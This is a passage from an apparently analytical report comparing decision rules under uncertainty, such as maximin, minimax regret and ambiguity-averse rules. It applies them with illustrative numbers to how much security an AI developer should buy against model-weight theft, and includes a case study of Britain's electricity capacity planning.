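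The third condition is doubtful because the theft of an extreme model causes harm of 500 at every security level, and SL5 only lowers its probability from 10% to 2%. If any chance of that theft is unacceptable, SL5 is unacceptable too, and the principle favours not training the model. If a 2% chance is acceptable but a 10% chance is not, the developer is relying on the difference between two probabilities that, under the first condition, it cannot reliably estimate.

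*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak, 2019) keeps much of maximin's caution without considering only the worst case. People may reasonably differ in how much they care about bad outcomes compared with good ones. Buchak argues that when a policy affects people whose attitude to risk is unknown, policymakers should presume the most cautious reasonable attitude. The argument carries over to weight security, because most of the harm from a theft could fall on outsiders whom nobody consulted. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (Buchak, 2023) holds that this kind of risk avoidance supports precaution better than ambiguity aversion does.

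The method takes each probability p of doing at least a certain amount better than the worst case and replaces it with a smaller number, such as p². Under the optimistic forecast, this lowers the weight on an ordinary model from 0.90 to 0.81 and doubles the weight on an extreme one to about 0.02. The weighted harm rises from 18.5 to 31, which is just low enough for SL3 to remain the best level. With p³ it is 43, and SL4 becomes best. Under the pessimistic forecast, SL4 remains best until the power exceeds 11 and SL5 is best above that, though few people would call that much caution reasonable (illustrative numbers).

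## Savage's minimax-regret rule

Savage called maximin "ultra-pessimistic" in 1951, in a passage that lecture slides from cemmap, a British research centre, reproduce. His alternative chooses the level whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the loss minus the best loss available in the same outcome:

R(a, s) = L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s)

In the illustrative example, the best available losses are 4 for an ordinary model (at SL2), 20 for a serious one (at SL4) and 50 for an extreme one (at SL5). Subtracting them from the loss table gives the regrets:

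| Level | Ordinary model | Serious model | Extreme model | Largest regret (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 41 | 251 | 251 |
| SL3 | 0.5 | 13 | 103 | 103 |
| SL4 | 6.5 | 0 | 10 | **10** |
| SL5 | 36.1 | 22 | 0 | 36.1 |

The rule picks SL4. SL5, the maximin choice, is the best level for an extreme model but wastes 36.1 on an ordinary one.

Like the expected-loss rule, minimax regret is unaffected by a loss that is the same at every level, so the commercial failure that changed the maximin choice doesn't change this one. Minimax regret also works better than maximin when security can't stop a thief. In an illustrative case where a state would steal an extreme model with a probability of 0.90 at every level, maximin drops to SL2. The largest regrets at the four levels are 41, 13, 9 and 39, so minimax regret still selects SL4.

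### How much the largest harm matters

If an extreme model would cause harm H, SL4's regret for that model is 0.08H − 30. SL5's largest regret stays at 36.1 because it comes from the ordinary model. The rule therefore switches to SL5 only when H exceeds about 826. The next table compares the two worst-case rules using illustrative numbers, with the smallest harm kept at 5.

| Level chosen | Largest harm admitted: maximin | Largest harm admitted: minimax regret |
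|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Below 6.7 | Below 8.3 |
| SL3 | 6.7 to 35 | 8.3 to 67.5 |
| SL4 | 35 to 375 | 67.5 to 826 |
| SL5 | Above 375 | Above 826 |

The serious model does not affect the choice. The loss at any one security level rises linearly with harm, while the lowest available loss rises more and more slowly, because better-protected levels become the best option as harm grows. The gap between the two, which is the regret, is therefore always largest at one end of the range of harm, so adding intermediate outcomes does not change the choice.

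Without a cap on harm, maximin cannot rank the levels, but the regret rule can. No other level does better than SL5 against a very dangerous model, so SL5's largest regret remains 36.1 and the rule picks it. If the developer can also abandon the training run, at an illustrative loss of 100, the regret rule selects abandonment instead once the largest harm considered exceeds 7,800. Maximin does so above 3,000.

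Harsanyi's objection to maximin also applies to minimax regret, because a developer that considers a harm of 830 possible has to pay for SL5, however unlikely a model that harmful is.

### A continuous choice of protection

Suppose the developer can adjust protection smoothly and knows only that the model will need a level somewhere between a and b. Each level of shortfall costs u and each level of excess costs o. If the developer chooses x, its regret is o(x − a) when the model needs only a, and u(b − x) when it needs b. Raising x increases one and reduces the other, so the largest regret is smallest where they are equal:

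o(x − a) = u(b − x), which gives x = (o·a + u·b) / (o + u)

If the level needed is between 2 and 5 and the ratio u/o is 9, the minimax-regret level is (2 + 45) / 10 = 4.7. The expected-loss rule also gives 4.7 under a uniform forecast, in which every need between 2 and 5 is equally likely, because that is the forecast's 90th percentile. A developer that uses the minimax-regret formula because it has no forecast therefore chooses the same level as one that minimizes expected loss under a uniform forecast.

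The calculation counts only a mismatch between need and protection as loss. A perfect match has zero loss, so the lowest available loss is zero in every outcome, and regret equals loss. Minimising the largest loss is then the same as minimising the largest regret. The two rules diverge in the loss table because the lowest available loss there is 4, 20 or 50, depending on the outcome. Wald regarded problems in which the lowest available loss is always zero as typical. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) recalls thinking that the idea of regret was Wald's until Wald disowned it.

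A developer limited to whole levels would choose SL5 under the formula, since its largest regret is 3o and SL4's is 9o. In the regret table, SL4 has the smallest maximum regret because the step to SL5 costs far more than the steps below it. The formula, like the quantile formula for expected loss, does not include this difference in cost.

### Using test results

Like Arrow, Savage objected that maximin can make evidence worthless. He imagined someone who suspects that a ladder is defective. A new ladder costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 if it isn't. Throwing the old ladder away is the only way to be sure of losing no more than 1, so plain minimax requires doing so no matter how many tests the ladder passes.

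Regret also includes the gain that the person gives up. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2. If a test is right 95% of the time, following its result has an average regret of 0.45 when the ladder is defective and 0.1 when it is sound. Under the regret rule, the person should therefore follow the test.

A developer's tests work in the same way. Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a developer has prepared SL5 and can run a test on an early checkpoint that correctly predicts 95% of the time whether the model will be extreme. One plan is to use SL5 if the test indicates an extreme model and SL4 otherwise. The plan's largest average loss is 50.5, compared with 50 for using SL5 regardless of the result, so maximin selects SL5 regardless. The plan's largest average regret is 8.0, compared with 10 for using SL4 regardless, so the regret rule selects the plan.

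The developer may not keep to that plan. A positive test doesn't rule out an ordinary model, so if the developer redraws the regret table after the result, every entry is the same as before and the rule picks SL4. To fix this, Halpern and Leung (2013), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, multiply each hypothesis's regrets by a weight. When evidence arrives, the hypothesis that made it most probable gets a weight of 1, and the others get proportionally less.

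In the example, a positive test leaves the extreme model with a weight of 1 and reduces the other two to 0.05 / 0.95, or about 0.05. SL5's largest weighted regret is then 1.9 and SL4's is 10, so the developer moves to SL5 as planned. With enough evidence, nearly all the weight ends up on one hypothesis, and the rule makes the same choice as minimizing expected loss. Halpern and Leung stress that the method is appropriate only if the process generating the evidence is stable. That is doubtful for tests of a model that is still changing.

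### Options that nobody chooses

An option's regret depends on which other options are available. Suppose the harm from an extreme model is 823 instead of 500. SL4's largest regret is then 35.84 and SL5's is 36.1, so the rule selects SL4. If SL2 is removed, which the developer was not going to choose, SL3 becomes the best level for an ordinary model, with a loss of 4.5, and SL5's largest regret falls to 35.6. SL4's is still 35.84, so the rule now selects SL5, even though the losses at SL4 and SL5 have not changed. These numbers are illustrative.

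Minimax regret violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that adding or removing an unchosen option should not affect the choice among the rest. Expected loss and maximin satisfy it because they score each option by its own losses alone. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954.

Deleting SL2 changes the regret rule's choice only if the extreme harm is between 820 and 826, because SL2 and SL3 do almost equally well with an ordinary model. Adding a specially designed option can change the choice in many more cases. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, prove that if one option has a lower loss than all the others in some outcome, adding a suitable new option to the list will make the regret rule choose that original option.

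In the original example, where the extreme harm is 500, a contractor that wants to sell SL5 to the developer can help its case by proposing a government facility as another option. The facility costs 60, of which the government will refund 40 if the model proves extreme. Assuming for simplicity that nobody can steal weights from it, its loss is 20 for an extreme model and 60 otherwise. Its largest regret is 56, so the developer will not choose it. But because it is now the best option for an extreme model, it raises SL4's largest regret from 10 to 40. SL5's largest regret is still 36.1, so the rule now picks SL5. These numbers are illustrative.

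A decoy that does well with an ordinary model has less effect. Its loss cannot be below zero, and SL2's loss is only 4, so the decoy can raise the harm at which the rule switches to SL5 from 826 to at most 876.

Anderson and Zachary worry most about public planners who choose among projects from competing firms. In one of their examples, a planner selects only Y when firms propose projects X, Y and Z, but selects both X and Y when nobody proposes Z. The firm behind Z could therefore get X rejected by proposing a project it never expects to build.

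The rule can also produce circular preferences. Suppose option X has losses of 0, 1 and 3 in three outcomes, Y has losses of 1, 3 and 0, and Z has losses of 3, 0 and 1. If only X and Y are available, the rule picks Y, because its largest regret is 2 and X's is 3. It also picks Z over Y and X over Z by the same margin.

The rule can also choose differently when decisions are made together. In an illustrative example, a developer has two training runs whose models will turn out alike, and the extreme harm is 823. If the developer decides on each run separately, the rule selects SL4 for both. If it decides on them together, the rule selects SL4 for one and SL5 for the other, because the largest regret is then 42.6, compared with 71.7 for two runs at SL4. A developer might welcome this as a hedge, but it makes one run's security depend on whether the same committee handles both.

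Anderson and Zachary suggest measuring regret against the median option instead of the best one. A single extreme option has little effect on the median, and this version still picks SL4 when the contractor's decoy is on the list. A contractor that could submit several options might shift the median, however.

Making the rule fully independent of irrelevant alternatives would turn it into expected loss. Consider a rule that combines each option's regrets into one score. When an improvement in a third option raises the regret of the other two in one outcome, it raises both by the same amount, and independence requires that this not change how those two compare. The trade-off between regret in one outcome and regret in another must therefore be the same whether the regrets are large or small. Anderson and Zachary prove that, for a continuous score and at least three options, only a weighted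 sum of the regrets meets this requirement. The weights act as probabilities, so the rule minimises average regret, which is the same as minimising average loss.

### Axioms for minimax regret

Defenders of the rule reply that every rule gives up something. The mathematician John Milnor began the formal comparison with Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, a study of the axioms behind several rules for decisions without probabilities. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, extend Milnor's results. Maximin and minimax regret have six axioms in common:

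- For any given list of options, the person can rank them all without going in circles.
- The labels on the outcomes and options don't matter.
- An option that does better in every outcome is preferable.
- Splitting one outcome into two identical ones changes nothing.
- Rankings carry over when the losses change gradually.
- If two options are equally good, tossing a coin between them is at least as good as either.

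Maximin fully satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, but minimax regret satisfies it only when the new option is never the sole best in any outcome. Under minimax regret, deleting SL3 from the example therefore cannot change the choice, whereas deleting SL2 can.

In return, minimax regret satisfies a stronger independence axiom. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer will cancel the training run, in which case the security level makes no difference. The axiom requires that this chance not affect how the developer ranks the levels. Maximin can violate the axiom if the loss after a cancellation varies with the outcome. In a study of statistical decisions, Stoye (2011) identifies this axiom as the one that selects minimax regret over maximin.

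Another 2011 paper by Stoye, *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives as the observable sign of ambiguity. On that view, a developer that switches to SL5 when SL2 is no longer available shows that it has no settled probabilities. This explains the behaviour, but a buyer's suppliers can still exploit it.

The axiom about labels is harder to defend for model weights. It requires the developer to make the same choice if the ordinary and extreme models swap places in the table. That makes sense only if the developer has no reason to consider one more likely than the other, and few developers are in that position. An expected-loss rule fully satisfies both kinds of independence but violates the axiom about labels whenever it assigns the two models different probabilities.

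Puppe and Schlag add a condition: the axioms single out minimax regret only if the possible losses in different outcomes overlap. The example narrowly fails this condition, because the largest loss for an ordinary model in the loss table is 40.1 and the smallest for an extreme one is 50. If no other losses were possible, the axioms would also allow rules that ignored one of those outcomes. Including the option of abandoning the run would restore the overlap, because its loss is 100 in every outcome.

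*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) addresses the conflict between a plan and a later test result by using Stoye's axioms to derive a regret rule that stays consistent as data arrive. The rule requires full independence of irrelevant alternatives for options whose outcomes depend only on the data. In effect, the developer needs definite probabilities for the test results but can remain unsure what those results imply about the model.

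Minimax regret also provides no way to choose between options with the same largest regret. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem in AI agents trained on mazes. An adversary picked the mazes with the highest regret, including pairs that the agent could not tell apart and so could never master together. Training concentrated on those and neglected ordinary mazes, where the agent could still improve. Beukman and colleagues hold fixed the behaviour that minimises the largest regret, then minimise the largest regret in the remaining mazes, and repeat. A developer could similarly use regrets in other outcomes to choose between two SL4 designs with the same largest regret. Nordbrock had already shown, in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion* (1974), that an iterated version can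 satisfy eight desirable properties that no common rule satisfies together, though only for certain kinds of problem.

### A compromise between forecasters

Savage also proposed regret as a way for people with different beliefs to decide together. Each member calculates their regret for every option, which is its expected loss minus the expected loss of the option they consider best. The group then chooses the option whose largest regret among the members is smallest. The table applies this rule to the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts from the illustrative example.

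| Level | Optimist's regret (illustrative) | Pessimist's regret (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 3.55 | 27.75 |
| SL3 | 0 | 7.70 |
| SL4 | 3.30 | 0 |
| SL5 | 31.82 | 24.12 |

SL4 is the compromise between the optimist and the pessimist. The optimist would prefer SL3 but thinks SL4 is only 3.30 worse, while the pessimist thinks SL3 is 7.70 worse than SL4. Savage expected groups to accept such a compromise when the largest regret is small, since no member would then see the choice as a serious mistake.

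Savage acknowledged that the rule is "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion counts the same whether one person holds it or a hundred do. He also noted that members might lie about their beliefs to influence the result. Lying would not help the optimist here, because even if it claimed to be certain that the model would be ordinary, its regret at SL4 would rise only to 6.5, below the pessimist's 7.70 at SL3.

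### How many scenarios matter

Anderson and Zachary ran a small test of minimax regret against minimax cost, their name for minimising the largest loss. They drew random costs between 0 and 1 for three options in two equally likely scenarios, applied each rule, and recorded the average cost. It was 0.3286 for minimax regret and 0.3429 for minimax cost. The best possible average, achieved by minimising expected loss with the known probabilities, is 0.325, so minimax regret came close without using the probabilities. However, the costs in this test had no pattern, whereas the losses from weight theft rise together as models get more dangerous.

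They also found that if a planner chooses n quantities, each of which can vary continuously, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the solution, however many the planner studies. This applies to both minimax regret and minimax cost, provided that the solution is unique and the regret or cost curves have a suitable shape. With a single quantity, two scenarios are enough, as in the formula above, where only a and b matter. The limit does not apply to choices among separate options. In an example with three yes-or-no projects, removing any one of five scenarios changes the decision.

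### Electricity capacity in Great Britain

For more than a decade, Great Britain has used minimax regret, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide how much protection to buy against electricity shortages. Each year the system operator recommends how much generating capacity the government should secure through auctions. Too little capacity risks power cuts, and too much wastes consumers' money. Like an AI developer, the government has to commit years before it knows how much protection it will need.

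Anderson and Zachary examine the 2015 recommendation, for the winter of 2019–20. The operator put the cost of unmet demand at £17,000 per megawatt-hour and the cost of new capacity at £49,000 per megawatt. If it knew which scenario would occur, it should keep buying capacity until another megawatt would prevent less than about 2.9 megawatt-hours of unmet demand (49,000 / 17,000). That happens when the expected time in shortage falls to about 2.9 hours, close to the official standard of three hours a year.

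The operator did not know which scenario would occur, so it considered 19, made up of five main ones and 14 variations, such as a harsher winter. Minimax regret gave 47.8 gigawatts (GW). The two most extreme variations, one in each direction, determined this figure. The other 17 scenarios could have changed without affecting the recommendation, as long as they stayed between those two. The operator had avoided assigning probabilities to its scenarios, but it still had to judge which extremes were plausible enough to include. In 2017 it thoroughly tested how sensitive the result was to that choice, and that year's recommendation held up. In 2021 a government-appointed panel of experts was still concerned about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

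The method is still used but now has a smaller role. According to the *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026*, published by the British energy department (DESNZ, 2026), the operator has replaced many of its scenarios with statistical simulations. The regret analysis uses fewer scenarios as a result, and it no longer gives the level of reliability that ministers have been accepting. The operator therefore added a risk premium in 2025 and again in 2026. It recommended 5.0 GW for the auction held one year ahead of delivery, including a premium of 0.4 GW, and 41.4 GW for the auction held four years ahead.

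The energy minister accepted both figures in July. He set aside 0.5 GW of the larger amount for a later auction (Shanks, 2026, *Security of Electricity Supply*). Both auctions should take place in March 2027, and the targets may change before then.

The panel supported the premium but called it ad hoc. It wanted the government to review the values for unmet demand and new capacity, which are more than ten years old, together with the three-hour standard. It also asked the operator to clarify how the method will become fully stochastic, with targets based on probability distributions and an explicit allowance for risk.

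The panel assumes that any system operator will tend to buy slightly too much capacity, because it gets some of the blame for a blackout but doesn't pay for the excess. The panel has no evidence that this operator has substantially exploited its position. An AI developer that sets its own default level has the opposite incentive, because it pays for the security while outsiders bear much of the harm from a theft. Under minimax regret, the developer could justify SL4 instead of SL5 by leaving every harm above 826 (an illustrative number) off its list.

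## Ambiguity-averse rules

The expected-loss rule needs one set of probabilities, while maximin and minimax regret use none. Ambiguity-averse rules suit the usual case, in which a developer takes two or three forecasts seriously and has no good way to choose among them.

### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices in which many reasonable people deliberately depart from Savage's axioms. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the first urn. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black would each need less than a 50% chance in the second urn, and the two chances must add up to 100%.

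Another urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People typically prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". The second pair differs from the first only in that yellow wins both bets, so the sure-thing principle requires anyone who prefers red to black to also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Maximin, Hurwicz's rule and minimax regret don't explain the pattern either, because they treat the two bets in each pair as equally good or rank both pairs the same way.

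Ellsberg proposed that people judge each bet by its average payoff under their best guess and its average payoff under the worst forecast they consider reasonable. They give the first a weight of ρ, which measures their confidence in the best guess, and the second a weight of 1 − ρ. The table sets ρ at 1/4 and values a win at 6.

| Bet | Best-guess average | Worst reasonable average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
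| Red | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Black | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red or yellow | 4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Black or yellow | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The scores match the usual choices. As people learn more about the urn, ρ rises towards 1 and the rule approaches expected value.

A follower of Savage would object that this counts the bad possibilities twice, since the best guess already includes them. Ellsberg imagines the reply that a person may know how little evidence supports the best guess. The rule then leads to options whose value depends little on which forecast is right, without giving up much if the best guess is correct. Some people changed their choices when they saw the conflict with Savage's axioms, but many did not, including Savage himself, according to Ellsberg.

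Another objection is that anyone can remove the ambiguity by choosing the colour with a coin toss, which makes the chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. *Learning about the Ellsberg Paradox reduces, but does not abolish, ambiguity aversion* makes a similar point about people who are free to pick their colour. Explaining the paradox to them made them less averse to ambiguity but didn't eliminate the aversion. A developer has no equivalent of the coin toss, because a more dangerous model is worse for it at every security level and it can't bet on the model being dangerous.

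### Choosing by the worst forecast

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which a journal published in 1989, gave the best-known rule of this kind. Stated in losses, a developer would apply it as follows:

1. List the forecasts that it considers reasonable.
2. Calculate the expected loss at each security level under each forecast.
3. Note the largest of these figures for each level.
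4. Choose the level where that figure is smallest.

In the illustrative example, the average harm is 18.5 under the optimistic forecast and 73.5 under the pessimistic one. The largest expected losses for SL2, SL3, SL4 and SL5 are 45.10, 25.05, 17.35 and 41.47 respectively, so the rule selects SL4. Adding any forecast with an average harm between 18.5 and 73.5 would not change these results.

Because every loss in the example rises with harm, the pessimistic forecast is the worst one at all four levels, and the developer acts like someone who believes the pessimist. The rule differs from believing a single forecast only when the options have different worst forecasts, as the urn bets do. For security levels, that can happen when the developer is also unsure how well each level works.

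Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, two of which set it apart from expected utility. The first is a weaker form of independence. If you prefer one option to another, you must still prefer it after mixing each with the same chance of a fixed, certain result. Standard independence also requires this when the added option is itself uncertain, which rules out any benefit from hedging. The second is the coin-toss axiom that maximin and minimax regret also satisfy. A person who meets these two conditions and the usual ones on ordering and continuity acts as if they had a set of forecasts and judged each option by the forecast that is worst for that option. If the set contains every possible forecast, the rule becomes Wald's maximin.

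Few people would ignore their best guess entirely. Suppose the developer takes the optimistic forecast as its best guess and uses Ellsberg's rule with a weight w on the pessimistic one. With illustrative numbers, the average harm it acts on is 18.5 + 55w, which exceeds the SL4 cut-off of 35 when w is above 0.30. The developer therefore stays at SL3 if it is more than 70% confident, in Ellsberg's sense, in the optimistic forecast.

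*Objective and Subjective Rationality* separates the choices that need this kind of caution from those that don't. A choice is objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternative under every forecast in the set, and subjectively rational if its worst expected result across the forecasts is at least as good as the alternative's. In the example, SL3 is better than SL2 and SL4 is better than SL5 under both forecasts. The developer can therefore reject SL2 and SL5 without taking a view on ambiguity, and needs a rule only to decide between SL3 and SL4.

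### Contamination

A developer with just one forecast can also allow for the chance that it is badly wrong. Under the contamination rule, which comes from robust statistics, it trusts the forecast except for a share ε of the probability, which could belong to any outcome. The worst case puts that whole share on the most harmful outcome:

Average harm = (1 − ε) × base forecast's average + ε × largest harm

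In this illustrative example, with the optimistic forecast and a largest harm of 500, the average passes 35 when ε is about 0.034 and 375 when ε is about 0.74. So SL4 is best if the developer thinks the chance that its forecast is worthless is between about 3.4% and 74%, and SL5 is best if it thinks the chance is higher.

These thresholds depend on the cap, the largest harm the developer allows for. If the share ε fell on a harm of 5,000 instead, the thresholds would drop to about 0.0033 for SL4 and 0.072 for SL5. The rule is still much less sensitive to the cap than maximin, because a developer can offset a higher cap with a smaller ε. But the developer has to choose both numbers without guidance from the rule.

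The same difficulty affects any set of forecasts. Halpern and Leung point out that forecasts inside the set count fully, while those just outside it don't count at all. With the illustrative Pareto forecasts and no cap on harm, a set of tail indices from 1.1 to 2 has a worst average harm of 55, which gives SL4. Extending the set down to 1.01 raises the worst average to 505 and gives SL5, and extending it to 1 makes the average infinite. The rule therefore makes the security level depend on where the set ends, even if the developer can't tell these indices apart.

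Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, objects on different grounds that rules of this kind relax the demand for exact probabilities but still assume a finished table of options and outcomes. Helgeson describes planners who start from an existing policy and ask when it would fail. One study of Boston's water supply set a target of meeting demand in 95% of years, then worked out which combinations of temperature and rainfall would miss it. Climate scientists only had to judge how likely those conditions were. The cut-offs simplify the question for a developer in the same way. At SL3, the developer need only ask forecasters whether the average harm exceeds 35. The drawback is that a single line between success and failure does not show how bad a failure would be.

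### Knowing only the average and the spread

Sometimes a developer can estimate roughly how much protection a model will need and how far off that estimate might be, but not the shape of the probability distribution. The economist Herbert Scarf solved this problem for inventories in 1958. In his version, a seller knows only the mean μ and standard deviation σ of demand, and chooses the stock level that minimizes the largest expected loss across all distributions with those two values. This is the worst-forecast rule with all of those distributions as the set of forecasts.

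As before, u and o are the costs of each level of shortfall and excess. Let y be the margin of protection above μ. Half the total of shortfall and excess costs depends on how far the need D is, on average, from the chosen level. That average distance cannot exceed √(σ² + y²), so the expected loss is at most

((u + o)/2) × √(σ² + y²) − ((u − o)/2) × y

The margin that minimises this bound gives Scarf's formula:

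Best level = μ + (σ/2) × (√(u/o) − √(o/u))

If a shortfall is nine times as bad as an excess of the same size, the best level is μ + 1.33σ. With a bell-shaped forecast it is μ + 1.28σ, so not knowing the shape raises the level by only 0.05σ. The worst distribution has a 90% chance that the need is slightly below average, at μ − 0.33σ, and a 10% chance that it is far above, at μ + 3σ.

For ratios below about 7.5, Scarf's formula gives a lower level than the bell curve does. At a ratio of 4, Scarf's margin is 0.75σ and the bell curve's is 0.84σ. Guarding against the worst shape can therefore mean choosing less protection, because most of the protection may be wasted under that shape. At a ratio of 99, however, Scarf's margin is 4.9σ and the bell curve's is 2.3σ, so the shape of the forecast matters a great deal.

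In the illustrative example, the optimistic forecast has a mean need of 2.21 on the SL scale and a standard deviation of 0.64, so at a ratio of nine the formula gives 3.06. The pessimistic forecast has a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, which gives 4.17. These results are close to SL3 and SL4, the levels that minimise expected loss in the loss table. The agreement is partly luck, since this formula too ignores the rising cost of each step. The formula also requires a finite standard deviation, which a sufficiently fat-tailed forecast doesn't have.

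### Smooth ambiguity

Judging by the worst forecast alone ignores how plausible that forecast is. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) proposes a rule that accounts for this. The developer calculates the expected loss under each forecast, transforms those figures with a function φ that exaggerates large losses, and averages the results using the probability it gives each forecast. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as minimising expected loss.

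Suppose the developer gives the optimistic forecast a weight of 0.8 and the pessimistic one 0.2, and that φ squares each expected loss. Bold type marks the smallest figure in each of the last two columns.

| Level | Optimistic forecast | Pessimistic forecast | Average loss (illustrative) | Average of squares (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 12.10 | 45.10 | 18.70 | 523.9 |
| SL3 | 8.55 | 25.05 | **11.85** | 184.0 |
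| SL4 | 11.85 | 17.35 | 12.95 | **172.5** |
| SL5 | 40.37 | 41.47 | 40.59 | 1,647.7 |

SL3 has the lower average loss, but its expected loss nearly triples if the pessimistic forecast is right, while SL4's rises by less than half. Squaring the expected losses therefore favors SL4. The developer switches to SL4 when the weight on the pessimistic forecast reaches 0.30 without squaring, 0.17 with squares and 0.09 with cubes. As the power rises, the rule approaches the worst-forecast rule, which picks SL4 even if the pessimistic forecast is almost certainly wrong.

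A developer that squares each forecaster's expected loss dislikes the gap between what two forecasters expect. A risk-averse developer following Savage's axioms might instead square the losses themselves, because it dislikes the gap between a theft and no theft even when it knows the probabilities. Klibanoff and colleagues regard it as a key feature of the model that the forecasts and their weights describe the ambiguity, while φ separately describes the developer's attitude to it. Two directors could therefore agree on the forecasts and weights but disagree about φ.

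But the developer needs a probability for each forecast, and a Bayesian would ask why a developer with those probabilities doesn't combine the forecasts into one and use only that. The choice of φ is also hard to justify. If the developer faces another certain loss of 50 at every level, the averages of squares become 3,869 for SL3 and 3,968 for SL4, so the rule switches back to SL3 for a reason unrelated to security. An exponential φ would avoid this.

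Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, gave the rule new axioms and studied the case in which a person believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. Capability forecasts might fit that case if AI progress were steady enough, but forecasts of harm from theft fit it badly because thieves try to keep their thefts secret. In 2010, the economist Larry Epstein challenged the rule's foundations with Ellsberg-style thought experiments. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* replied that the rule handles them naturally and in some respects better than the worst-forecast rule.

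### Penalties for implausible forecasts

Under variational preferences, which Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini introduced in 2006, the developer considers every forecast but assigns a penalty to the less plausible ones. A security level's score is its expected loss minus the penalty, under the forecast that makes this difference largest. The developer picks the level with the lowest score. The worst-forecast rule is the special case in which forecasts in the set have no penalty and all others have an infinite one.

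Engineers and economists who work on robust control use a penalty of θ times the relative entropy between a forecast and the base forecast, which measures how easily data could tell the two apart. The score then has a simple form:

Score of a = θ × ln(Σ P(s) × e^(L(a, s)/θ))

With the optimistic forecast as the base, this rule picks SL3 if θ is above about 73, SL4 if θ is between 4.2 and 73, and SL5 if θ is below 4.2 (illustrative numbers). The rule penalizes a level more if an extreme model would cause greater losses at that level. At a θ of 73, for example, the forecast used to score SL3 gives the extreme model a probability of 6.9%, while the one used to score SL4 gives it 1.9%.

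The exponential makes the rule unusable with a fat-tailed forecast. Under any Pareto forecast without a cap, every security level's score is infinite, even at a tail index of 2, where the expected-loss rule works well. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines aversion to ambiguity among models with a concern that the models themselves are wrong. A developer could use this distinction to separate doubt about which of two forecasts is right from doubt about whether either describes AI progress at all.

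### Why caution need not raise security

Under each rule so far, the developer has chosen a higher security level or kept the same one, except under Scarf's formula at low cost ratios. This is because the ambiguity was about the model's harm. Extra security prevents Δp × H of expected harm, so it is worth more when the forecast harm is higher. Ambiguity about the attackers and the defences has a different effect.

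Economists call a measure that makes a loss less likely self-protection, and one that makes it smaller self-insurance. A security level is self-protection. Helping likely victims to prepare for a theft is self-insurance. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012), in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, applied the smooth rule to both. They found that ambiguity aversion raises spending on self-insurance, but lowers spending on self-protection if:

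- the ambiguity concerns only the probability of one bad outcome;
- the measure lowers that probability by the same number of percentage points under every forecast;
- the person is averse to risk, and less so when richer;
- the bad outcome leaves the person poor enough compared with the others.

When the only outcomes are theft and no theft, the last condition means that a theft leaves the developer worse off. An ambiguity-averse developer acts as if theft were more likely. The measure is no more useful to this developer, because it lowers the probability of theft by the same number of percentage points either way, but its cost hurts more, because the developer gives more weight to the case where it pays that cost on top of the loss from a theft.

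Suppose a theft would do 30 units of harm, the developer itself pays for that harm, and badness is the square of the developer's total loss. Under one forecast, the theft probabilities are the example's usual 0.30 at SL3 and 0.10 at SL4. Under the other, attackers are stronger and both probabilities are 30 percentage points higher, at 0.60 and 0.40.

| Level | Badness, usual attackers (illustrative) | Badness, stronger attackers (illustrative) | Average |
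|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 333 | 657 | 495 |
| SL4 | 250 | 700 | 475 |

A developer that averages the two forecasts as equally likely should choose SL4, while one that judges by the worst forecast should choose SL3. SL4's extra cost of 7 adds 91 to the badness without a theft and 511 after one.

Snow (2011), in *Ambiguity aversion and the propensities for self-insurance and self-protection*, reached the opposite result. Alary and colleagues explain that Snow assumed protection cuts the probability of loss by the same proportion under every forecast, so it removes more percentage points when the danger is greater. In an illustrative example with losses measured in money, theft causes a harm of 30, and security costs 3 at SL3 and 10 at SL4. The theft probability is either 0.15 or 0.45 at SL3, and SL4 cuts it to a third. If the two cases are equally likely, the average total loss is 12 at SL3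 and 13 at SL4. The largest expected loss is 16.5 at SL3 and 14.5 at SL4, so a cautious developer who minimizes it chooses SL4, even though SL3 has the lower average loss.

The effect of ambiguity aversion also depends on when people pay for protection. *The Impact of Ambiguity Prudence on Insurance and Prevention* (Berger, 2014) studies people who pay in one period and may suffer the loss in the next. The cost then never comes on top of the loss, which removes the effect in the first table. If protection leaves the amount of ambiguity unchanged, what ambiguity-averse people will pay for a small reduction in risk depends on how their aversion changes as they become better off. Ambiguity aversion makes them willing to pay more if it falls, the same if it stays constant, and less if it rises. With the squares in the smooth rule above, it rises. Against the two sets of attackers in the table,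 the step from SL3 to SL4 is worth 5.5 under that rule, compared with 6 under a plain average.

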